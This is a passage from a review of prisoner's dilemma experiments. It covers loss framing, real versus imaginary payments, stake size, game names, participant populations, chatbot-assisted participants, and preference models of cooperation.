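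Kuper-Smith and Korn created losses by subtracting the same amount from every payoff. In a game with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, subtracting 2.5 gives 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so a player loses money only if she cooperates and her partner defects. Subtracting 6 gives 1, −1, −3 and −4, so she loses money unless she defects and her partner cooperates. In both games, if she thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she is 50 percentage points more likely to lose money by cooperating than by defecting.

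Subtracting 4 gives 3, 1, −1 and −2. Now the player makes a loss if her partner defects and avoids one if her partner cooperates, whatever she does herself. Her choice also doesn't affect whether she makes a loss when all the payoffs are positive or all are negative. Someone who wants to avoid losses should therefore cooperate less when only S is negative or only T is positive, and should not change her behaviour in the other cases. The K-index is 0.4 in every version, so it predicts no differences in cooperation.

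Four one-shot experiments supported the prediction. Each participant saw one version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Experiment | Participants | Defecting can avoid a loss | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (laboratory) | 83 | 39% | 64% |
| 5 (online) | 447 | 36% | 49% |
| 6 (online) | 603 | 39% | 66% |
| 7 (online) | 603 | 47% | 63% |

The evidence for loss aversion was less consistent. People cooperated less when all payoffs were negative than when all were positive in Experiment 6 (54% compared with 68%) and Experiment 7 (52% compared with 66%). The difference in Experiment 5 was smaller and not significant, and results from two related games did not fit loss aversion either.

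The main weakness of these experiments is that the choices were hypothetical. Kuper-Smith and Korn argue that people who avoid imaginary losses would probably avoid real ones too. They paid people real money in three other experiments, where the effect was much weaker, at about three points in the first and none in the second. But in those experiments people played repeatedly with the same partners and mostly copied each other's last move, so the payoffs could influence their choices less. It is therefore unclear whether real money or repeated play weakened the effect.

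If loss avoidance also occurs in paid one-shot games, how an experimenter describes the payments could affect the cooperation rate. In the $5 game at Santa Barbara, the experimenters could have paid everyone an extra $1.50 for showing up and subtracted $1.50 from every payoff in the table. Participants would have gone home with the same amounts, but S would have been a loss of 50 cents instead of a gain of $1.

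### Comparing cooperation rates between studies

A cooperation rate describes how a group behaved with a particular payoff matrix, so a group with a higher rate may be no kinder than one that played with different payoffs. Among students at Santa Barbara, 60% cooperated in one study and 23% in another, and the only planned difference between the games was $3 in the reward for mutual cooperation.

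The K-index is useful for predicting which of two games will produce more cooperation, but it cannot convert a rate from one game into the rate the same people would have produced in another. In the Santa Barbara game with K = 0.17, 23% cooperated. In a Nottingham game with K = 0.18, 33% of students and 50% of the workers who played once cooperated. The relationship between K and cooperation also varies from study to study. A rise of 0.1 in K was associated with about eight more percentage points of cooperation at Santa Barbara, but only about three across the Nottingham results.

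Researchers who want to compare two groups should therefore give both the same matrix, labels and description of the payments. Even then, the size of the difference may depend on the matrix. The Nottingham workers who played all eight games cooperated more than the students in every game, but the gap ranged from 2 to 17 percentage points.

The matrix also affects who counts as a cooperator. If the Santa Barbara player who values a stranger's dollar at 60 cents expects her partner to cooperate, she would cooperate at R = $5, where the threshold is 50 cents, and at R = $6, where it is 20 cents. She would defect at R = $4 and R = $3, where the thresholds are one dollar and two dollars, even though she cares about other people just as much. A researcher could estimate how much she values a stranger's dollar more precisely by having her play all four games, but the contrast between them might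 make her focus more on temptation than she would in a single game.

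## Does it matter whether the money is real, and how much there is?

Most one-shot experiments pay each participant a few dollars. Using imaginary money would be cheaper, so researchers would like to know whether people choose the same way when nobody pays them. Critics also worry that a few dollars is too little to show how people behave when cooperating is expensive. These questions need separate evidence, because going from nothing to $1 might change behaviour even if going from $1 to $100 did not.

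### The same students with and without payment

In *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026) had 259 students at the University of Verona play a sequential prisoner's dilemma twice, first for imaginary money in an online survey and then, at least a week later, for real money in a laboratory.

The survey described two people who each had €10 and could keep it or send it to the other, who would receive two and a half times as much. Two senders would end up with €25 each and two keepers with €10 each. Someone who kept the money while the other person sent it would have €35 and leave the sender with nothing. In the laboratory, students saw a payoff table with T = €19, R = €15, P = €6 and S = 0. EFF, the efficiency gain from mutual cooperation, was 0.60 in both games. Each time, the students said how they would respond as second mover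 to cooperation and to defection, and the researchers sorted them into types by these two answers:

| Type | Imaginary money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 83% | 78% |
| Free rider | 8% | 19% |
| Cooperates whatever the partner does | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperates only with a defector | 2% | 1% |

The number of free riders rose from 20 to 48, and the number who would cooperate regardless fell from 21 to 6. The drop in conditional cooperators was small enough to be due to chance.

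Of the 259 students in Verona, 187 (72%) were the same type in both games. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because most students were conditional cooperators (83% in one game and 78% in the other). If their answers in the two games had been unrelated, about 64% of students would still have been conditional cooperators in both, and matches among the other types would have brought the total to 66%. The actual figure was 6 points higher, out of a possible 34, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.18. Kappa is 0 when there is no more agreement than chance predicts and 1 when agreement is perfect.

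Predicting that every student would be a conditional cooperator for real money would have been right 78% of the time, more often than predicting from each student's survey answers. The survey was particularly bad at identifying free riders. Of the 48 students who were free riders for real money, 34 had answered as conditional cooperators when the money was imaginary, and only 8 had answered as free riders. The survey answers were still somewhat predictive, since 82% of the students who answered as conditional cooperators were conditional cooperators for real money, compared with 58% of the other students.

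The same level of agreement between plans and choices means more when people are evenly divided. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied private interviews that contestants gave before playing *Golden Balls*, a split-or-steal television show. In these interviews, 148 finalists clearly stated their plans, and 70% did what they had said. Since 68 had planned to split and 80 to steal, chance would have produced only about 50% agreement. Kappa is about 0.40, more than twice the Verona figure, although the raw agreement was slightly lower. Those who changed their minds did so about equally in both directions.

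### Can an imaginary game replace a paid one?

Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that well-designed hypothetical games "can reliably substitute incentivized experiments". Their results support this for estimating how many students are conditional cooperators. But the claim is too strong for free riders, because the survey found fewer than half as many of them as the paid game and did poorly at identifying which students they were.

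It is harder to say how much of the difference was due to payment. The researchers changed the description and the payoffs so that students would not repeat their earlier answers. The students also moved from a web page to a laboratory, and everyone did the survey first. The new payoffs probably don't explain the extra free riding, because defecting on a cooperator gained €10 in the survey and only €4 in the laboratory. But a story about sending money to someone may encourage generosity more than a table does. Some students would probably also have switched types even if both games had paid, and measuring that would require a group that played the paid game twice.

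The imaginary game still predicted how students played for real money better than anything else in the survey. The survey also included 30 questions about cooperation skills, a short personality questionnaire, and questions about trust, altruism and returning kindness. It asked students whether they do their best in a team regardless of others, aim for the greatest result with the least effort, or do their part only if others do. Neither the personality and cooperation-skill scores nor the combined teamwork score predicted who would be a conditional cooperator for real money. More patient students were less likely to be conditional cooperators, but this result did not hold up when the researchers analysed the questions one by one. The association with conditional cooperation was then in the expected direction for a question about choosing a gift and in the opposite direction for one about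 returning favours.

The teamwork score did correlate with being a conditional cooperator in the imaginary game, so a researcher who tested the teamwork questions only against imaginary choices might have concluded that the questions worked.

### Comparing paid and unpaid groups

Other researchers have had some participants play for real money and others for imaginary money, to test whether this changes average behaviour. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, randomly assigned 756 Mechanical Turk workers to one of four games, with either up to $1 or nothing at stake. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part. In the dictator game, people gave away 44% of the imaginary money but only 33% of the real money. Playing for real money made no significant difference to contributions in the public goods game or to either player's behaviour in the trust game.

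None of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma, so the public goods result is the most relevant here, but it is not very precise. If the workers were evenly divided, about 95 played each version. If their contributions also varied as much as those of the Tokyo students who could give any part of 150 yen, the standard error of the difference between versions would be about five percentage points. Payment could have lowered contributions by several points without the experiment detecting it.

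A much larger body of data supports the same conclusion. *Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, combined 2,340 records from six decades of research. Among games in which people did not keep the same partner, paid studies had slightly less cooperation than unpaid ones. For a study with a cooperation rate of 50%, the estimated difference is about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 1. Studies that paid for only some choices, selected by lottery, had about the same cooperation as other paid studies. The studies also differed in other ways, and the statistical adjustments may not have removed all the effects of those differences.

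Payment therefore seems to have a small effect on average cooperation, and perhaps none. The Verona results show that an average can change little while many individuals change their choices. The share of students who returned cooperation as second movers fell from 91% to 80%, but 57 of the 259 changed their answer to that question.

### Raising the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by ten makes no difference to the player who values a stranger's dollar at 60 cents, because her losses and her partner's gains grow by the same factor. But suppose another player would pay up to $3 to avoid feeling mean. She cooperates in the Santa Barbara game that paid $5 for mutual cooperation, because cooperating costs her at most $2. With payoffs ten times larger, it costs at least $10, so she defects. Larger stakes should therefore reduce cooperation if people will pay only a fixed amount to behave decently.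 Many economists, including Steven Levitt and John List, expect selfishness to grow with the stakes.

Experiments that gave different stakes to different people have mostly found weak effects on cooperation. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, describe a three-person public goods experiment in which the stakes made little difference. They also cite a sequential prisoner's dilemma in which higher stakes did not significantly affect first movers, but second movers returned cooperation less often. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that people playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma online cooperated about as often as people playing in a laboratory for stakes ten times larger, although the difference in setting may also have affected the result. By contrast, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, cite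 a 1968 prisoner's dilemma experiment with 216 participants in which larger stakes led to more defection.

*Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 3,233 participants, did not cover the prisoner's dilemma. Larger stakes reduced gifts in the dictator game by about 0.15 standard deviations, and by more when the stakes differed more widely. They had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. *Institutions and Cooperation* covers the prisoner's dilemma, but its main analysis compares paid with unpaid studies and does not include the amount at stake.

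### When people see several stakes

Yamagishi and colleagues got a very different result when they had the same people play for several stakes. They recruited 479 residents of suburban Tokyo, who decided whether to keep a sum of money or give it to a partner, who would receive double. Each person played for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 and $12.50), with a new partner each time. When both players chose at the same time, 85% cooperated at 300 yen. Cooperation fell steeply as the sum grew, and three-quarters of those who kept the 1,500 yen had given away the 300 yen.

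The risk of losing more to an exploitative partner does not fully explain why people cooperated less at higher stakes, because cooperation also fell among second movers whose partners had already cooperated and could no longer exploit them. The residents always saw the smallest sum first, so Yamagishi and colleagues ran another experiment in which 162 students played 30 games in random order. The sums were only 100, 200 and 400 yen, and cooperation again fell sharply as they grew. On average, the students cooperated in 45% of games, close to the 47% among Tokyo residents of a similar age, who had played for several times as much. The students seem to have judged each sum against the others they saw.

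The researchers call such people "moral bargain hunters", who do the decent thing when it is relatively cheap. They also had 434 of the Tokyo residents play a single game with 1,000 yen, in which they could give any multiple of 100. The average gift was 32%. The following table shows how often the people at the two extremes had cooperated when they faced several stakes:

| Choice in the single game | At 300 yen | At 800 yen | At 1,500 yen |
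|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 1,000 yen (40 people) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Gave nothing (151 people) | 71.5% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

Most people who gave nothing in the single game were willing to give up 300 yen when they could compare it with larger sums. Gächter and colleagues found a similar pattern with temptation, which reduced average cooperation only among people who played several games. Varying the stakes within a session may therefore create much of the effect being measured.

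### Large prizes on television

The British game show *Golden Balls* had much larger stakes than university experiments can usually afford. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The average jackpot was £13,416, half were above £4,300, and the largest was £100,150. Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. The figure was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45% for larger ones, with no clear further decline above £1,500.

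Burton-Chellew and West also found more stealing at larger stakes, but their 286 contestants came from the first three series of the same show, so this is largely the same evidence. Results from other shows differ. Stakes had no important effect in the American show *Friend or Foe*, and cooperation rose with the stakes in a Dutch one. Contestants on those shows built up the prize by answering trivia questions, so people playing for large sums may have differed from the rest in other ways. The *Golden Balls* jackpot depended mostly on a random draw, which makes its evidence about stakes more convincing.

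However, the amount of money alone cannot explain the pattern, because players in the $5 Santa Barbara laboratory game cooperated less often (51%) than contestants playing for £500. Contestants seem to have compared the jackpot with what it might have been. Before the final draw, the host announced the largest possible jackpot. In the early episodes, doubling this figure raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points for a given actual jackpot. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants who had watched the show already knew what a typical jackpot was.

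The show also differs from a strict prisoner's dilemma because stealing is only weakly dominant, since it pays no more than splitting if the opponent steals. A contestant who expects her opponent to steal can split without losing any money and look generous on television. Looking generous is probably worth about the same whatever the jackpot, so it could outweigh £100 but not £20,000. Cooperation could therefore fall as the stakes rise on television, even if it would not among anonymous players. Van den Assem and colleagues point out that the audience could also discourage splitting, since contestants don't want to look like suckers.

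The finalists also talk to each other before they choose. Those who promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. Across the studies in *Institutions and Cooperation*, cooperation was higher when players could communicate, by the equivalent of a rise from 50% to about 63%. The finalists have also spent two rounds bluffing and voting people off, and contestants were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with an opponent who had voted against them. So although the finalists play the final only once, they have a short shared history, and producers selected them partly for their characters.

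Nearly half of the contestants playing for thousands of pounds chose to split. Someone facing a £4,300 jackpot who thought her opponent equally likely to split or steal gave up an expected £1,075 by splitting. These choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that people cooperate in experiments only because the sums are trivial.

### What a stake of a dollar or two can support

A dollar or two is enough to show that someone will give up real money for a stranger, which an imaginary choice cannot show. It is also usually enough to compare treatments, as long as every group plays for the same amount. The comparison estimates the treatment's effect at that stake, and the effect could differ with more money.

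Small stakes are less useful for predicting whether an individual would cooperate if it cost a week's wages. The Tokyo experiments tested the same people only at amounts up to about $12.50, and many changed their behaviour even within that range. A game with small stakes cannot distinguish someone who would cooperate at almost any price from someone who would stop at $3. Offering each person several prices would distinguish them, but it would also encourage people to look for chances to cooperate at a lower cost.

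Larger payments also mean that a fixed budget covers fewer participants. Suppose a researcher has $3,200 to test whether new instructions raise cooperation from about 50%. At $2 each, the budget pays for 1,600 people. If half of them get the new instructions, the difference in cooperation rates between the two halves has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. At $20 each, the budget pays for 160 people and the standard error is about 8 points, so the experiment could easily miss a ten-point increase.

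## How do the participants and the setting change the result?

About half of people cooperate in a typical experiment, but results vary widely. The largest collection of these experiments is the Cooperation Databank, an online archive whose studies can be searched and combined by software. According to *The Cooperation Databank*, it covers 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies. Experts coded each study on 312 variables, so researchers can compare experiments with different payoffs, participants or procedures.

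*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) tests the common belief that Americans have become less cooperative. It combines 660 cooperation rates from 511 American prisoner's dilemma and public goods studies, which had 63,342 participants, most of them students. When players could give part of their money, the cooperation rate is the average share they gave.

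The study's *Supplementary Materials* list seven extreme rates, from 93% to 97%, that the researchers left out, and how many standard deviations each lay from the average. These figures imply that the average rate was close to 50% and that about two thirds of the rates lay between roughly 31% and 69%, which makes a result of 35% or 65% quite ordinary. Some of the studies used repeated games or let players talk, so the figures are only a rough guide to the anonymous one-shot game.

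### A slow rise since the 1950s

Yuan and colleagues estimated that cooperation rose from 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017, as Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports. They adjusted for differences between the studies in the type of game, group size, the share of men, whether the game was repeated, and whether players could talk or punish each other. They also adjusted for payoffs, using the K-index for prisoner's dilemmas and, for public goods games, the share of each contributed dollar that each member gets back.

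Changes in payoffs do not seem to explain the rise in cooperation. Later studies tended to have slightly lower K-index values, which should have reduced cooperation, but the adjustment for payoffs is crude. In one version of the analysis, cooperation was about one percentage point higher when the index was 0.1 higher, compared with about eight points at Santa Barbara and three across the Nottingham results. Studies with different payoffs also differ in many other ways, which may hide much of the payoffs' effect. Year and all the adjustments together explained only about 11% of the variation in cooperation rates.

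The timing of the rise is also uncertain. When Yuan and colleagues allowed the trend to bend at three points, cooperation rose from 1968 to 1999 and then stayed level. When they allowed four, cooperation did not clearly rise in any single period. Experimenters may have changed their methods over six decades in ways the databank does not record, so the trend need not mean that Americans became kinder.

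*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a similar analysis of 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019, also found an increase. Cooperation rose by roughly 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with 0.15 in the American analysis, although the Chinese estimate is imprecise.

### Students and online workers

Most of what researchers know about the game comes from studies of students. In the American data, the 626 student samples and the 34 other samples had similar cooperation rates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from students cooperating about 5 percentage points less than others to about 8 points more.

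When Gächter and colleagues gave students and Mechanical Turk workers the same eight games, the students cooperated in 37% of their choices and the workers in 49%. The workers also expected more cooperation from their partners. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports that in another one-shot game, 37% of participants cooperated in a laboratory and 47% on Mechanical Turk, where the stakes were a tenth as large. That difference was not statistically significant.

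The Nottingham students may have cooperated less for reasons other than being students. They were at a British university, while most Mechanical Turk workers are American, and the workers were also older and more varied in income and education. The American data come from one country but mix many different games. A study that gave the same game to students and other adults from the same town would separate these explanations better than either set of data.

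### Students of economics

Economics students have a reputation for selfishness, partly because of an experiment that Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). In their one-shot game, about 60% of economics students defected, compared with 39% of other students. Everyone played the same game, so the payoffs cannot explain the gap. But the players met before they chose, and some could make promises, so the result may not apply to anonymous strangers.

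The American meta-analysis does not support economics students' reputation for cooperating less. They cooperated slightly more than psychology students, other students and non-students, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 23 samples consisted of economics students, and the databank did not record the subject studied for 261 others. The confidence interval for the comparison with psychology students runs from economics students cooperating about 3 points less to their cooperating about 9 points more. A gap as large as the one found in 1993 is therefore unlikely to be typical, although the meta-analysis compares groups that mostly played different games.

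Less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics, so even a reliable gap in cooperation between economics students and other students would not show that economics courses make people less cooperative.

### Age and sex

Gächter and colleagues cite four studies in which older people cooperated more than younger ones. Yuan and colleagues could not test this in the American meta-analysis because they left out samples outside a narrow age range. Van den Assem and colleagues found that on the television show *Golden Balls*, young men split the jackpot less often than young women. Men split more often the older they were, and among older contestants they split more often than women.

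In the largest study of individual differences, a team from Bonn and Frankfurt gave more than 100,000 people in 125 countries a choice between keeping more money and helping to fund a climate charity. Men and women cooperated equally often on average worldwide, and age made no difference, but more educated people cooperated more, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026). In the American meta-analysis, too, the share of men in a study did not predict its cooperation rate. These averages could hide opposite effects in different countries or age groups, as the television results suggest.

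### Countries

*Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 1,506 studies in 70 societies, found very little variation between societies after adjusting for ten features of the experiments. But two large studies that ran the same experiment in many countries did find differences:

| Study | Countries | Lowest | Highest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues, average share given | 42 | 34% (Japan) | 49% (Bolivia) | 41% |
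| Andre and colleagues, share who cooperated | 125 | 28% (Egypt) | 92% | 69% |

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma online. Each person played twelve times, each time with a new partner and without learning the results. They started each game with ten units of money and decided how many to give to the partner, who would receive double. The money was imaginary in most countries, but the researchers paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and this made no significant difference. Americans gave 48% on average and Britons 43%, so nationality might account for part of the gap between the Nottingham students and the Mechanical Turk workers.

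*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reported country-level results from the same project as the Bonn and Frankfurt study. The polling company Gallup interviewed the 50,339 participants by telephone or in person, and the interviewer matched each one with a stranger from the same country. In the American version, each participant could take $100 or $70, and a climate charity would get $400 if both took $70. The standard deviation of cooperation rates across countries was four times what chance would produce.

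However, this game is not a prisoner's dilemma as defined here. If only the players' own money counts, T and P are both $100, and R and S are both $70, so two cooperators each end up with less than two defectors. People face a dilemma only if they value the donation. The average participant expected 47% of people to cooperate. Someone with that expectation should take the $70 if she values each dollar of the donation at more than 16 cents, because giving up $30 gives her a 47% chance of donating $400. Someone who does not care about global warming, or distrusts charities, should take the $100 no matter how generous she is to strangers. In the 114 countries with real payments, each participant's choice had only about a 1 in 1,140 chance of being carried out, so cooperating cost less than three cents on average.

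The game and the sample can change which countries look cooperative. Egypt had the lowest cooperation rate in the climate game (28%), but Egyptians gave 41% of their money in the prisoner's dilemma, almost exactly the average for all 42 nations. The country results from the two games correlate at only about 0.29, and neither set correlates with the estimates from the meta-analysis of 70 societies.

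Andre and colleagues suspect that the meta-analysis missed real differences because it had to adjust statistically for very different experiments. This seems plausible, since about 80% of its samples were Western, leaving roughly 300 studies for all other societies, and the American data show how poorly such adjustments can capture the effect of payoffs. Countries probably differ when everyone plays the same game, but neither of the studies that used one game everywhere provides a general ranking of countries by cooperation.

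### The name of the game

Changing the name of the game can change the cooperation rate, even with the same kind of people and the same payoffs. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game.

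The researchers had asked dormitory advisers to name the students most likely to cooperate and those most likely to defect. The two groups cooperated about equally often, and the name of the game predicted their choices much better than the advisers did. A second experiment, in which instructors made predictions about Israeli air force trainees, had similar results. The students knew they would play several rounds, so some may have cooperated at first in the hope that the other player would cooperate later. The effect of the name in a one-shot game could therefore be larger or smaller.

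In *Social framing effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues tested the effect in a one-shot game. People again cooperated more when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", this time compared with the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when the second player could respond to the first player's move, and also when only one player had a choice. If the word "community" simply made people want to be kind, it should have worked in those versions too. The researchers concluded that the name mainly changes what players expect from each other.

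The names of the options can matter even when they have no moral meaning, as the labels A and B did in the one-game study by Gächter and colleagues. The payoffs had much less influence on what those workers expected. The larger gain from mutual cooperation raised the expected chance of cooperation by only about two percentage points, and the other payoff changes had even smaller effects. However, people who thought cooperation ten percentage points more likely were themselves about six points more likely to cooperate.

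In one study, giving the choices moral labels increased cooperation only when participants faced punishment. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* compared the neutral labels A and B with "I cooperate" and "I cheat". The moral labels also made people more willing to pay to punish a partner who defected.

### Who can see the choice

Even when players are anonymous to each other, the experimenter might know what each person chose. Researchers can prevent this with a double-blind procedure, in which nobody can link a choice to a name. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues used this procedure in the dictator game in 1994, and nearly two thirds of people gave nothing to the other person, far more than in ordinary versions. Susan Laury, James Walker and Arlington Williams used a double-blind procedure in a public goods game in 1995 and found no clear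 drop in contributions.

The public goods result is more relevant because that game is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In a dictator game, keeping everything is plainly ungenerous. A person who defects in a prisoner's dilemma can tell herself and the experimenter that she expected her partner to defect, so she may have less to gain from secrecy. The two experiments did not test this explanation, and they also differed in many other ways.

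For half of the twelve choices, Romano and colleagues told participants that their decisions would be published under a pseudonym they had picked. Participants gave more when their choices were public, but only by about 0.1 of their ten units. A pseudonym probably offers little reputation to protect, so people might respond more strongly if their real names were published.

In *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2017), 154 students at a Chinese university played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They cooperated significantly more, even on the first move, when they knew who their opponent was. But each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, so cooperating on the first move could benefit a player later. Students who know each other can also retaliate after the experiment, which gives them another selfish reason to cooperate.

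Knowing a little about a partner can affect cooperation even in a single encounter. Romano and colleagues told participants that some partners were from their own country and others from a particular foreign country, and told them nothing about the rest. People gave about 0.3 units more to compatriots than to the other partners. They did so in private as well as in public, so concern for reputation is unlikely to be the main reason. They also expected compatriots to give more.

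### Chatbots in online samples

Online experimenters can no longer assume that a person wrote every answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Fewer may bother to use one in the prisoner's dilemma, where they only have to choose between two buttons. But some participants are now entirely automated. In 2025, Sean Westwood reported building a program that answered surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

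If participants ask a chatbot for advice, how much this distorts the cooperation rate depends on which chatbot they use. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) asked two chatbots 100 times each for advice on a one-shot public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 answers. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

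Suppose half of the real people in a sample cooperate and chatbots supply a fifth of the answers. If the chatbots always defect, the measured rate is 40%. If they cooperate half the time, the rate stays at 50%, so researchers could not detect the chatbots from it. The individual data would still be misleading, because a fifth of the supposed people have no attitude to strangers. Comprehension questions would not screen out the chatbots, since a chatbot can work out payoffs from a table.

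Real participants may also change their behaviour because they suspect that others use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube tested this in April 2026 with volunteers from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens, worth 10 cents each, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. The researchers told 81 people that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and another 80 that they could not use it themselves but that others in their group might.

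Those who knew that others might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 in the other condition. The paper's figure of 29% comes from dividing the difference by the lower average. The evidence is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.1 to 4.4 tokens.

The share of conditional cooperators was no lower when others might use AI (80% compared with 73%), and the share of free riders was almost the same (13% and 12%). So the drop in contributions does not seem to come from conditional cooperators turning into free riders, although conditional cooperators responded less strongly to what others gave. Expected contributions hardly changed. Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI and thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate.

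AI may not be the only reason for the drop. The people who contributed less had also learned that they were banned from using AI when others were not, and they may have resented the unequal rule. The researchers could test this by giving some members another advantage, such as a calculator or advice from a friend. Atella-Suri and Kube also cite a 2025 experiment by Shen and colleagues that included a prisoner's dilemma. People without AI help saw partners who had it as colder and more competitive, but the overall cooperation rate did not change significantly.

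### Calling someone a cooperator

If two thirds of people cooperate in the Community Game and one third in the Wall Street Game, and the experimenter assigned the names at random, then at least a third of people would cooperate under the first name and defect under the second. At most a third would cooperate under both names, and at most a third would defect under both. A researcher who sees someone cooperate in the Community Game therefore can't assume that the same person would have cooperated in the Wall Street Game.

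The effect of the game's name does not rule out a cooperative trait. Naming the game after Wall Street could make everyone less likely to cooperate, while the most cooperative people remain more likely to do so than the rest. To find out, researchers would need to test the same people under different conditions and see whether those who cooperate more in one also do so in another. The advisers' failure to predict their students' choices is some evidence against a strong trait, but the advisers may have been poor judges of how people treat strangers.

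Until such a test supports a broader claim, it is safest to say only that a cooperator gave up a small sum for an unknown partner, in a game with a particular name and particular payoffs, given what she believed about that partner.

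## Why do people cooperate when defecting pays more?

Economists usually explain cooperation in the one-shot game by social preferences, meaning that people care about what others receive as well as what they earn themselves. Players with such preferences may have different motives. One may want her partner to have more money, while another only dislikes ending up with more than her partner. Someone else may cooperate because she thinks it is right, or because she has misunderstood the game. They all make the same choice, so researchers need more than the cooperation rate to tell these motives apart.

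### Valuing the partner's money

The simplest model is altruism, in which a player values each dollar her partner gets at *w* dollars of her own. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth R + *w*R to her and defecting is worth T + *w*S. She does at least as well by cooperating if

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

If her partner defects, cooperating is worth S + *w*T and defecting is worth P + *w*P, so the condition becomes

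*w* ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Each fraction is the amount the player loses by cooperating divided by the amount her partner gains. In the Santa Barbara game, where T = $7, R = $5, P = $2 and S = $1, the fractions are one half and one fifth, the thresholds already calculated.

A player with a *w* of one third would, strangely, cooperate with a defector but defect on a cooperator. Giving up $1 gains a defecting partner $5, while giving up $2 gains a cooperating partner only $4. If she didn't know what her partner would do, she would cooperate only if she put the chance of her partner cooperating at 50% or less.

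Second movers are usually more willing to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. In the sequential game run by Blanco and colleagues, the payoffs were 17, 14, 10 and 7 units, so a second mover who cooperates gives up 3 units and gains the first mover 7, whatever the first mover did. An altruist who values another person's unit at more than three sevenths of their own would therefore cooperate with cooperators and defectors alike, and one who values it at less would cooperate with neither. Yet about half of the students in that game returned cooperation, while nearly all second movers in earlier experiments answered defection with defection. Unless those experiments had very different payoffs, altruism alone cannot explain the difference.

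### Disliking inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different model in 1999, in which a player cares about her own money but also dislikes unequal outcomes. Each dollar by which she falls behind her partner bothers her as much as losing α dollars, and each dollar by which she gets ahead bothers her as much as losing β dollars. Economists often call α envy and β guilt.

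If her partner cooperates, she gets R by cooperating, with no inequality. By defecting she gets T but ends up T − S ahead, which is worth T − β(T − S) to her. She does at least as well by cooperating if

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

In the $5 game this threshold is one third. If her partner defects, she gets P by defecting, again with no inequality. If she cooperates, she gets only S and falls behind, which is worth S − α(T − S) to her. Since S is less than P, she defects however strong her envy or guilt. A player with enough guilt is therefore a conditional cooperator, and a player with less is a free rider.

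When both players choose at the same time, a conditional cooperator has to guess what her partner will do. Suppose a player in the $5 game has envy of 0.5 and guilt of 0.6:

- If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 7 − 0.6 × 6 = 3.4, so she is 1.6 better off cooperating.
- If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 and defecting is worth 2, so she is 4 worse off cooperating.

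A player who would willingly return a stranger's cooperation may still defect if she doubts that her partner will cooperate. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *q*, she cooperates when 1.6*q* is at least 4(1 − *q*), so *q* must be at least 4/5.6, or about 71%. Players of this game guessed on average that 48% had cooperated, and with that expectation she would defect. Defection may therefore reflect pessimism about others rather than selfishness.

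Much of her caution comes from envy. Without it, cooperating with a defector would leave her only 1 worse off than defecting, and she would cooperate if she thought the other player was at least 38% likely to do so. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people's envy is at least as strong as their guilt. Raising her envy to 0.6 to match her guilt would move the threshold only slightly, to 74%.

### Other motives with the same predictions

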